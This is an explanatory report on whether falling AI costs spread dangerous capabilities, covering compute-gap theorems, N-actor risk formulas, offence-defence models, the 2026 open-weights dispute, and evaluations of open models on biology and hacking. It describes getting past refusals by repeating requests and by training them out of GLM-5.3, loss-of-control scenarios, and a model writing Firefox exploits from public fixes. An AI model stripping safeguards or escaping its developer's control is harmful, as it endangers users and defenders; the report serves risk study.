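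| Year | Fixed budget, success rate | Growing budget, success rate | Gap in points | Fixed budget, tasks before a failure | Growing budget, tasks before a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 12.6% | 11 | 0.016 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 20% | 95% | 75 | 0.26 | 21 |
| 6 | 80% | 99.97% | 20 | 4.1 | 2,986 |
| 8 | 98.5% | 99.9998% | 1.5 | 66 | 429,982 |

After four years the richer developer has 81 times as much compute and leads by 75 points. After eight years it has 6,561 times as much compute, but its lead has fallen to 1.5 points.

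The last two columns show the average number of tasks that each of the same systems completes before its first failure. This number has no ceiling, and the richer developer's advantage on it grows from 81-fold to 6,561-fold. Tucker and colleagues made the same point in 2020. A seemingly small increase in the success rate, from 99% to 99.9%, raises the expected number of tasks before an error from 99 to 999. The success rate is probably the right measure if somebody checks each result, but the number of steps before a failure matters more if a system has to work through thousands of steps alone.

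For measures without a ceiling, Fogelson and colleagues found that the outcome depends on how fast the measure grows compared with log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. In the example, compute after t years is 4^t for one developer and 12^t for the other. Taking the logarithm once gives t × log 4 and t × log 12, which keep moving apart. Taking it again gives log t + log log 4 and log t + log log 12, which always differ by about 0.58. A measure that grows in step with log log C therefore leaves a constant gap. The measure is meek if it grows more slowly than log log C and mighty if it grows faster. The theorem also requires the measure to grow in a regular way in the long run.

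Log log C grows very slowly. Squaring compute from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP adds only about 0.7, so most unbounded measures that people use are likely to grow faster. Ratings in several board games rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, and the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete appears to rise faster still, as a power of compute. On measures like these, the richest developers keep their lead as long as their compute grows faster than everyone else's.

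### What this means for the leadership claim

The leadership claim holds only if the leading developers stay ahead. The theorems support this for measures with no upper limit, but many dangerous tasks have a natural ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues give three examples: reliably reproducing a software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign, and guiding a novice through important steps towards a weapon. Once a cheap model does such a task well enough, most of the danger already exists, and a leader gains almost nothing by doing it slightly more reliably.

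The leader can still help if protection depends on something with no obvious ceiling, such as how quickly defenders find new flaws or how much software they search, because its lead can then last. But attackers benefit from speed and scale too. For a task with a ceiling, the leader can mainly give defenders more time.

In the worked example, the richer developer's system reaches a 50% success rate after 2.8 years and the poorer developer's after 5, a head start of 2.2 years. For a harder task, with 1,000,000 in place of the 1,000 in the formula, the head start doubles to 4.4 years, so harder capabilities take longer to spread in this model. The measured lag of open-weight models is much shorter, mainly because the companies that publish them have large budgets and can learn from the leaders' models.

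Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window", when trusted organisations can study powerful AI models and design safety procedures before everyone has access to the models. They suggest that a responsible organisation could gain more time for safety research by investing faster. The same advantage would also let a small group accumulate power, and in their theoretical model the fastest investor need not be the responsible one.

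The choice of measure also matters for loss of control. The share of tests on which a model misbehaves cannot exceed 100%, but a more capable model may do more damage each time it misbehaves. If the damage per incident grows fast enough, the expected harm can rise even while incidents become rarer. A cheap model and a frontier model can therefore have the same safety score even when the frontier model is much more dangerous.

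### Whether everyone shares the progress

Poorer developers catch up only if better chips and algorithms reach them. Fogelson and colleagues show that any steady rate of shared progress is enough in the long run, but a slower rate can make the wait much longer. In the worked example, the developer with a fixed budget quadruples its compute each year and reaches 98.5% after eight years. If its compute only doubled each year, this would take 16 years. With hardware progress alone, at the paper's rate of 1.36-fold a year, it would take about 36.

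*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the MMLU-Pro scores and training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate gains shared across the field from those specific to each company. At the frontier, greater compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance, so secret methods contributed little to the leaders' advantage. Shared progress reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of the period.

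Secret methods mattered much more for small, efficient models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a low score of 15% fell 50-fold, and company-specific methods contributed about as much as shared progress did. Developers without those methods would have seen a smaller fall. But the company figures are hard to interpret. Microsoft appeared to use its compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times as efficiently. Mertens and colleagues count better datasets and the use of teacher models as company advantages, and outsiders could copy some of these. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company, with the most efficient tenth using compute at least 41 times as efficiently as the least efficient tenth.

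Even a published method may help rich developers more, if it saves more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much extra compute the models then needed. At small scales, they could explain a total gain of less than 100-fold. Extrapolating to larger runs, they attributed most of the rest to two changes that become more valuable with scale: the switch to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

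Mathematically, progress of this kind acts like faster growth in the richer developer's spending. It delays convergence on a bounded measure but doesn't prevent it. The bias towards large training runs might also change under a long-term limit on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers might then turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If so, a compute cap could speed up the kind of progress that helps small developers most.

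### Whether the leaders keep spending more

A leader's permanent advantage on unbounded measures depends on its compute growing faster than everyone else's. If the richer developer in the worked example stops increasing its budget after year four, both developers' compute then grows fourfold a year, and the richer one stays 81 times ahead instead of extending its lead. By year eight it completes about 5,300 tasks before a failure, compared with 66 for the poorer developer.

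Fogelson and colleagues point out that developers can keep raising their spending only if their revenue rises quickly enough to pay for it. If customers stop paying much more for better models, the gap in compute may shrink. Spending matters less for gaps on bounded measures. Fogelson and colleagues prove that these gaps still close, though more slowly, if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that halting the growth in investment after five years hardly changed the gap in loss, because the richer developer was already getting little from each extra dollar.

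Poorer developers may not keep their budgets fixed either. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model developers who choose how much to invest in each ability to win more comparisons with their competitors. Those who are behind catch up if spending has diminishing returns and they can still improve at a rate that reflects the size of their gap. The result depends heavily on the second condition, which could fail where a large gap remains but extra spending brings little improvement.

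Raman and colleagues found a similar pattern in the ratings on LM Arena. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one fell by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66%. Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. Because these ratings have no formal ceiling, the gap would widen in a simple model where followers have fixed budgets. It may have narrowed because followers increased their spending or learned from the leaders' models, or because voters no longer notice when one answer is better than another. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. They also cover companies that compete near the frontier, some with very large budgets, and provide little evidence of how soon an individual with $1,000 could train something comparable.

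## Theoretical arguments on whether wider access raises total risk

When a dangerous capability gets cheaper, more people can misuse it and more can use it for defence. The few who had it first also lose some of their power over everyone else. The argument that wider access raises total risk starts from a short calculation.

### Counting the people who could cause a disaster

Suppose that N actors, who may be people, companies or states, each have a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, and that they act independently. The chance that none of them does so is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is:

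1 − (1 − p)^N

The table below uses p = 0.1%. In the last column, a defence stops nine attempts in ten, which lowers p to 0.01%.

| Actors | Yearly risk without the defence | Yearly risk with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

With a thousand actors, the defence cuts the risk from 63% to 9.5%, but the risk returns to 63% once ten thousand actors have the capability. If the number of actors keeps growing, a defence has to keep improving to hold the risk steady.

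The physician John Sotos used the same formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can destroy it. The median survival time is about 0.7/(Np) years, where N is the number of people with that ability and p is the chance per year that each one uses it. To estimate N for Earth, Sotos counted the people who had written at least five scientific papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives a median survival time of 3.8 years if each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilisation-ending plague. But nobody has measured p, and using this count for N assumes that anyone experienced with genetic techniques could use a weapon that doesn't yet exist.

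Survival times get much shorter if N grows. With ten actors and p = 0.1%, the median wait for the first disaster is 69 years. If the number of actors doubles every year, the median wait is less than six years.

### Where the calculation can mislead

N should include only the actors who have everything they need to cause a catastrophe. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts N at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, because almost nobody else can obtain and deliver enough weapons, even though bomb designs are comparatively well known. Cheap AI might give a thousand people instructions for making a pathogen when only twenty of them have the laboratory and practical skill to use them. At p = 0.1%, the yearly risk would then be 2%, rather than the 63% that results from counting all thousand. AI could still raise N by teaching the missing skill, and experiments can test whether it does.

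The formula also uses the same p for everyone, although most people would never attempt an attack. Adding harmless people to N doesn't change the risk, so the effect of wider access depends on how many of the newcomers are dangerous. Sotos points out that, for a given average p, unequal intent raises the risk. If 999 actors are harmless and one is certain to attack, the average p is still 0.1%, but the risk is 100% instead of 63%.

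The assumption of independence is also doubtful. For instance, nobody may know whether a certain kind of engineered virus would spread at all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it wouldn't, and that p is 0.2% for each actor if it would. The average p is still 0.1%, but the risk from a thousand actors falls to 43%, because there is a 50% chance that every attempt fails.

Nor does p stay constant. One successful attack may inspire others, or it may frighten governments into much stricter policing.

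Finally, the formula gives the chance of at least one disaster, which is the right quantity only if a single disaster is intolerable. For fraud or ordinary hacking, the total damage matters more. It grows in proportion to the number of attackers, and society can absorb some of it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if mass destruction became easy. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion without scarce uranium or plutonium, using only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Other scientists would rediscover the method even if a government tried to ban nuclear physics, and people would hide some glass and batteries if it tried to confiscate them. Even if only a tiny fraction of people wanted to destroy a city, that would be enough people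 to destroy many cities.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from carrying out illegal acts, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation, Bostrom means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

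A more destructive attack can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. Bostrom compares two weapons that each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions from one release, a single group could destroy civilisation, and he expects that this would probably happen within a few years. A cheap AI model that removed one obstacle to making a weapon might therefore add little to the risk from the bomb but a great deal to the risk from the pathogen.

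Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not specify which technology would be the dangerous one or when it would arrive, so it cannot show that a particular AI capability is too dangerous to spread.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, warns against relying too heavily on governance and doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups. The case for drastic measures depends on that trend. History doesn't settle whether the trend is real. Tabarrok has argued that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes, partly because death rates in conflicts show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* accepts that the lack of a trend is interesting but objects that deaths in conflict don't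 measure this balance. Two countries might have few war deaths because attack is hard, or because both are too frightened to start a war.

### When attackers and defenders both get better tools

In Bostrom's example, attackers get a new weapon and defenders get nothing. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies what happens when both sides increase their efforts together. It finds that in some conflicts this helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern it calls offensive-then-defensive scaling.

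One of their models concerns software flaws. A program has V flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. Each side finds its flaws at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can then expect to have this many usable flaws:

A × (1 − D/V)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search independently and find the same number. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender missed. If each finds 10, the attacker can use about 9. That number rises to about 25 if each finds 50, falls back to about 9 if each finds 90, and reaches zero once both find all 100. AI that makes the search cheaper for everyone would therefore increase the danger until each side finds half of the flaws, then reduce it.

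Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, a defender who fully covers a weak point can hold it. Second, with enough investment, the defender can cover every weak point. Third, at lower levels of investment, the attacker can find gaps. Fourth, an attack that fails at every point fails as a whole. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, and large numbers of them would get in each other's way, so doubling both missiles and interceptors roughly doubles the number of missiles that get through. Defence against engineered pathogens may be closer to the missile case, because nobody can vaccinate everyone in advance against every virus an attacker might choose.

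The software model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. In practice, defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. AI search may help defenders because attackers and defenders who use similar tools will tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show favours the defender.

The main objection to the model's hopeful ending is that finding a flaw doesn't fix it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) concerns "trailing-edge" organisations, which have little money and old systems, and so may have to rely on overworked staff against attackers who use AI. If defenders fix only 80% of the flaws they find, the attacker in the example can still use 20 after both sides have found all 100. An organisation that never installs the fixes remains exposed to all 100. The paper also notes that attackers already have more flaws available than they can exploit.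 Cheap AI could therefore increase the number of attacks by doing the work of exploiting those flaws, even if it finds no new ones.

This objection depends on how well defenders can use their tools. In contests between AI agents attacking and defending live systems, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found that the two sides did nearly equally well when the defenders also had to keep their services running. But both sides in these contests had an agent, which many small organisations don't have.

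### The case for wide access

Defenders and criminals often need the same tools, so keeping a dangerous tool scarce deprives both. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives the example of automated penetration testing, in which an AI system looks for weaknesses in a network by trying to break into it.

Having more defenders also helps in a way that N does not account for. When one volunteer finds a flaw in a widely used program and its maker distributes a fix, everyone who installs the fix is safer. Volunteers who work on different programs and in different languages find flaws that a few well-funded teams would miss.

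*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares how long withholding a model delays adversaries and defenders. A state agency or organised criminal group may steal a comparable model, distil one or use a foreign release, while the maintainer of a small software project may have to wait. Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated adversaries get an adequate substitute after 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years, with a constant chance of success at any moment. Under these assumptions, about 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute one year after the decision to withhold. An immediate release would also have given access to the remaining 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders.

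A third group is opportunists, such as petty criminals who would misuse a model if it were easy to get. They have almost no substitutes, so a release gives nearly all of them access for the first time. They may be less skilled, but there may be many more of them. Commey concludes that neither result makes release the better choice, partly because a developer can't recall published parameters. In a fuller version of the theoretical model, each of four policies, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, is best under some assumptions.

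One of these policies gives selected defenders the model before its public release. It helps only if they install their protection before adversaries find a substitute. Suppose installation takes six months on average and the head start also lasts six months. At Commey's rate for adversaries, the defenders have about a 52% chance of finishing in time. A one-year head start raises this to 64%, but even an unlimited one raises it only to 68%, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first.

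Wide access also protects people from whoever controls the best models. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that a country's defenders may lose access to a leading model because of its price, a lack of infrastructure or another government's export decision, while their adversaries keep using one. Defenders who have already downloaded an open-weight model can't lose it to an export decision.

### The open-weights letter and Anthropic's reply

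These arguments became a public dispute in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American models at much lower cost, and the Trump administration was considering measures against Chinese developers, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. PPC Land counted 77 by 27 July, and by 3 August there were more than 270, including Google, Meta and OpenAI.

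The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use in order to detect and respond to AI-enabled attacks. They say open models let many teams find flaws and develop safeguards, while closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Relying on a few closed providers would also concentrate control of critical technology. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of the parameters on release and modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban and ask governments to avoid premature restrictions.

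Anthropic didn't sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on 27 July that it had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He most feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and keep them for its own army and secret police. He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

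He disagreed with the letter mainly about defence. He argued that wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted models tested before release to settle such questions.

The two sides disagree less than the publicity suggested, since neither wants a general ban. They differ over what to assume until there is evidence, and each has a commercial interest in its answer. Many signatories sell chips, computing or services that become more valuable when good models are free, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. The letter's strongest examples come from software, where defenders can distribute a fix quickly, and Amodei's comes from biology, where they can't, so both may be right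 about their own examples. Tests would help less than Amodei implies, because they can show what a model does but not whether hospitals will install fixes or how many people will attempt an attack. He also doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails, and a rule against releasing it would be a capability cap.

### Misuse

Cheaper access raises the risk of misuse most clearly where a single success can be catastrophic and defence is slow, as with engineered pathogens. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that suggests attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. For these pathogens, the N-actor calculation is a fair guide to whether the risk rises, though not to how much, as long as cheap AI gives people the abilities they lack.

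The effect of wider access on the risk of software attacks may change over time. Cheap tools probably help attackers while defenders have found only a small share of the flaws, but may help defenders later if fixes reach the organisations that need them. A large software company could become safer while a rural hospital with access to the same models becomes less safe.

### Loss of control

High prices protect people from misuse because a criminal has to wait until he can afford the model. They don't protect people from a system that escapes its developer's control, because the developer could already afford to build it. If this danger first appears at a certain level of ability, it appears when the richest developer builds a system with that ability.

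In the previous section's worked example, the richer developer reaches 1,000 units of effective compute after 2.8 years, 2.2 years before the poorer one. If systems become hard to control at that level, the world faces the danger for those 2.2 years before the poorer developer can build such a system. Falling costs also make the danger arrive earlier. Without shared progress in chips and algorithms, the richer developer's compute would grow only threefold a year and take 6.3 years to reach the same level.

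The N-actor formula also shows that having few developers doesn't guarantee safety. If three leading developers each have a 2% yearly chance of losing control of such a system, the combined chance is about 11% over two years. Cheaper training might then raise the number of developers to thirty, and the risk to 45% a year. Rules that apply only to cheap or published models would not cover any of the risk in the first two years.

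Bostrom's paper includes dangers that need only a few actors. In 1954 American scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb that they expected to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute. Before the first nuclear test, scientists had checked whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. If they had made a similar mistake in that calculation and the atmosphere had been flammable, restricting the bomb to one government would not have prevented the disaster. Bostrom adds that the scientists might have gone ahead even if they had known of a 1% risk, because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. A few AI developers in a close race could be tempted to accept a similar risk.

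The software developer antirez, replying to Amodei, similarly argues that the first serious AI accident will probably happen inside a leading company, while staff are testing a new model. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites expert opinion that existing AI regulation doesn't cover models that developers use only internally. Keeping a model off the market therefore prevents customers from misusing it but doesn't remove the danger of an accident inside the company, and may leave fewer outsiders able to notice that danger.

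Wider access could reduce the risk somewhat if it lets more researchers study how models fail. But they would learn the most from models that resemble the dangerous ones, which are also the riskiest to publish.

### Concentration of power

Cheaper access generally lowers this risk, because customers can leave a provider that abuses its position and governments don't have to depend on a foreign company. It helps less in contests that reward only the best performer. Fogelson and colleagues note that even a tiny lead can be enough to win these. Free copies of last year's model would also do little against the secret military system that Amodei fears.

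Some measures against misuse increase the concentration of power. Bostrom thinks governments would need real-time worldwide surveillance to deal with any technology that makes mass destruction easy, and whoever ran it would have enormous power. He also describes narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. These would concentrate much less power, but they work only when people know which materials or services an attacker would need.

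## Experiments on what cheap and open models let people do

Researchers can test whether cheap AI gives people abilities they lacked by setting a task and comparing people who have AI with people who don't. Such trials are slow and expensive, so many researchers test the models alone and compare cheap or open ones with the best closed ones.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a working laboratory. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and all had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

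Seventy-six participants could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They got a list of goals, an equipped laboratory and an inventory that included materials they didn't need. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

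The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), and five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made anybody worse at the tasks, but so few people finished that the trial could also have missed a real benefit. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%.

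The results for individual tasks look somewhat better for AI. The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 80% against 63%, though excluding people who dropped out makes the two groups less comparable.

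Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but the interval includes no benefit and some harm. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because somebody who gets stuck early also misses every later step, so one early advantage can show up many times.

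For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. In the previous section's example, a thousand people had instructions for making a pathogen, but only twenty had the skill to use them. If AI raised the number of skilled people by the same proportion as in the trial, the twenty would become about 26, or 47 at the top of the interval. At p = 0.1%, the yearly risk would rise from 2% to 2.6%, or to 4.6% at the top of the interval. That would be a real increase, but even the higher figure is far below the 63% risk from a thousand capable attackers.

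The models in the trial had done very well on written biology tests, some of them better than experts. Chat records suggest that they helped the novices so little because they often produced wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task, and novices have trouble noticing such mistakes. The models' instructions for growing cells were usable. People in the AI group submitted their first request for materials sooner than the other group but asked for the correct ones no more often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Those who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least.

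A real attempt would be harder in some ways, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA assembly, and didn't ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project. But AI has improved since the study, and people are getting more practice with it. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make fewer errors in analysing sequences, where their participants got stuck. They warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

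The trial may be a better guide to today's free models. GPT-5 was among the strongest models participants could use, though only for the last two weeks, and open-weight models have since overtaken it on Epoch AI's general index. Anyone can now download a model about as capable overall as those in the trial, and the participants' models, like these downloads, had no safety filters. General scores are only a rough guide to ability in biology, so this suggests but does not prove that such a download would give a small benefit.

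### Retraining an open model to make it dangerous

A developer who publishes a model also has to consider how other people could modify it. OpenAI studied this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They gave it web browsing and practice tasks related to creating a threat for biology, and trained it on security puzzles for hacking. They then compared the altered versions with other open and closed models.

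Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", a level of dangerous capability defined in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), some existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

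Few criminals could have matched OpenAI's training methods in 2025, so the study was a fairly demanding test at the time, though OpenAI was judging its own product. Published weights also remain available as training methods improve, so someone may later get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI could.

OpenAI asked both whether the model could reach a fixed level of capability and whether it added much to what was already public. The two answers can diverge over time. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully claim to have added little, even as open models as a whole eventually pass any fixed level. Comparing a release with its predecessors is a fair way to assign responsibility for that release, but for Toner's fixed-capability targets, only the comparison with a fixed level will show the danger.

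### Open and closed models on hacking tasks

By 2026 the strongest open-weight models were much more capable than gpt-oss, and several organisations had measured how close they were to the frontier in hacking. The most detailed public comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It put two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, four to seven months behind closed models.

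One of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The tasks ranged from work for a technically trained beginner to work for someone with over ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

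The other test was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a weaker closed model from seven months earlier. The ability to carry out long attacks may therefore spread more slowly than single skills, though AISI puts less weight on this test because it has few such networks. The networks also have no defenders who respond to intruders, so completing an attack doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

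The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 and also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Two government bodies have found the same four-month lag in hacking, so the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain it.

In AISI's internal tests, open models released from January to September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months, so the lag seems to have shortened. A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability. In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI doesn't claim that open models will match those jumps as quickly as they caught up with earlier models.

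In August 2026, Z.ai said its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI*, 2026). *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports the results of Anthropic's later test of the model on a set of flaws in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system, in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be chance, so on this test an open model had caught up with Mythos Preview in about four months.

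Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also bases the longer cyber lag of six to seven months on GLM-5.3, using a broader set of tests. Anthropic's results warrant caution because it has a commercial interest in closed models, but Z.ai had made a similar claim about its own model.

### Safeguards and prices

Developers of open-weight models can't watch for misuse once people run their own copies, and the models may not refuse dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes open models as a few months behind on capability and far behind on safety. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, evaluated GLM-5.2 and recorded no refusals. When AISI tested V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, but testers repeated the request until it complied.

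Better refusals would slow down an impatient or unskilled user but wouldn't stop a determined one, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Anthropic trained the refusals out of GLM-5.3 and found that the altered model could still do most of its normal work. Z.ai's two-week delay could therefore help defenders only if they used that time, since users can remove any controls Z.ai added to the weights.

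AISI also compared costs, using the prices that the developers advertise:

| What the money buys | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |
| One full-length run on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |

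The short tasks give the fairer comparison, because both models finish the job. For the same result, GLM-5.2 cost about two-fifths as much as the closed model it matched, and V4-Pro about one forty-fifth. The network runs compare the price of an attempt, and V4-Pro's cheaper attempts got less far. Few attackers would give up because they had to pay $15 instead of $6, but scanning ten thousand programs as easy as the short tasks would cost about $150,000 at the Opus 4.6 price and under $3,000 at V4-Pro's.

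Defenders benefit from the same lower prices. *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, by the security company Semgrep, compares how well models detect flaws in code, a check programmers would want before releasing software. GLM-5.3 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 for a seventh of the cost. However, the newest closed models still found more flaws, and Semgrep could not yet explain why GLM-5.3's results varied so much between runs. A small software project may still be much better off with a cheap, slightly unreliable scan than with no scan.

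### The cost of turning a fix into an attack

A published security fix can help attackers until users receive it. Mozilla's browser, Firefox, is open source, so anyone can read changes to its code. Mozilla usually publishes a security fix in the code before it ships the next version, and it describes the fix as an ordinary improvement to avoid drawing attention. An attacker who recognises the fix can work out what was wrong and attack anyone who still has the old version. The time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users is called the patch gap.

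In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study of attacks on known flaws, Anthropic found that a Firefox fix was public for a median of 19 days before release. Attackers could rarely use that time, because turning a fix into an exploit took scarce expertise. Anthropic then gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working exploits for eight of them without help. It also built eight from 21 Windows fixes without access to the source code. At the time, though, only people Anthropic had approved could use Mythos Preview.

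In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry of Epoch AI tested whether a model that anybody can download could write such exploits. They gave GLM-5.3 each new version of Firefox and the information public on its release day. The model had to build a web page that would steal a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. A real attacker could use such a page to take saved passwords. After an initial instruction, the model worked alone for up to 48 hours per attempt.

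It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The fastest success took about 12 hours. If a fix is public for 19 days before the update is released, and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, the exploit works against every user of the current version for 17 days, and after that against anyone who hasn't installed the update.

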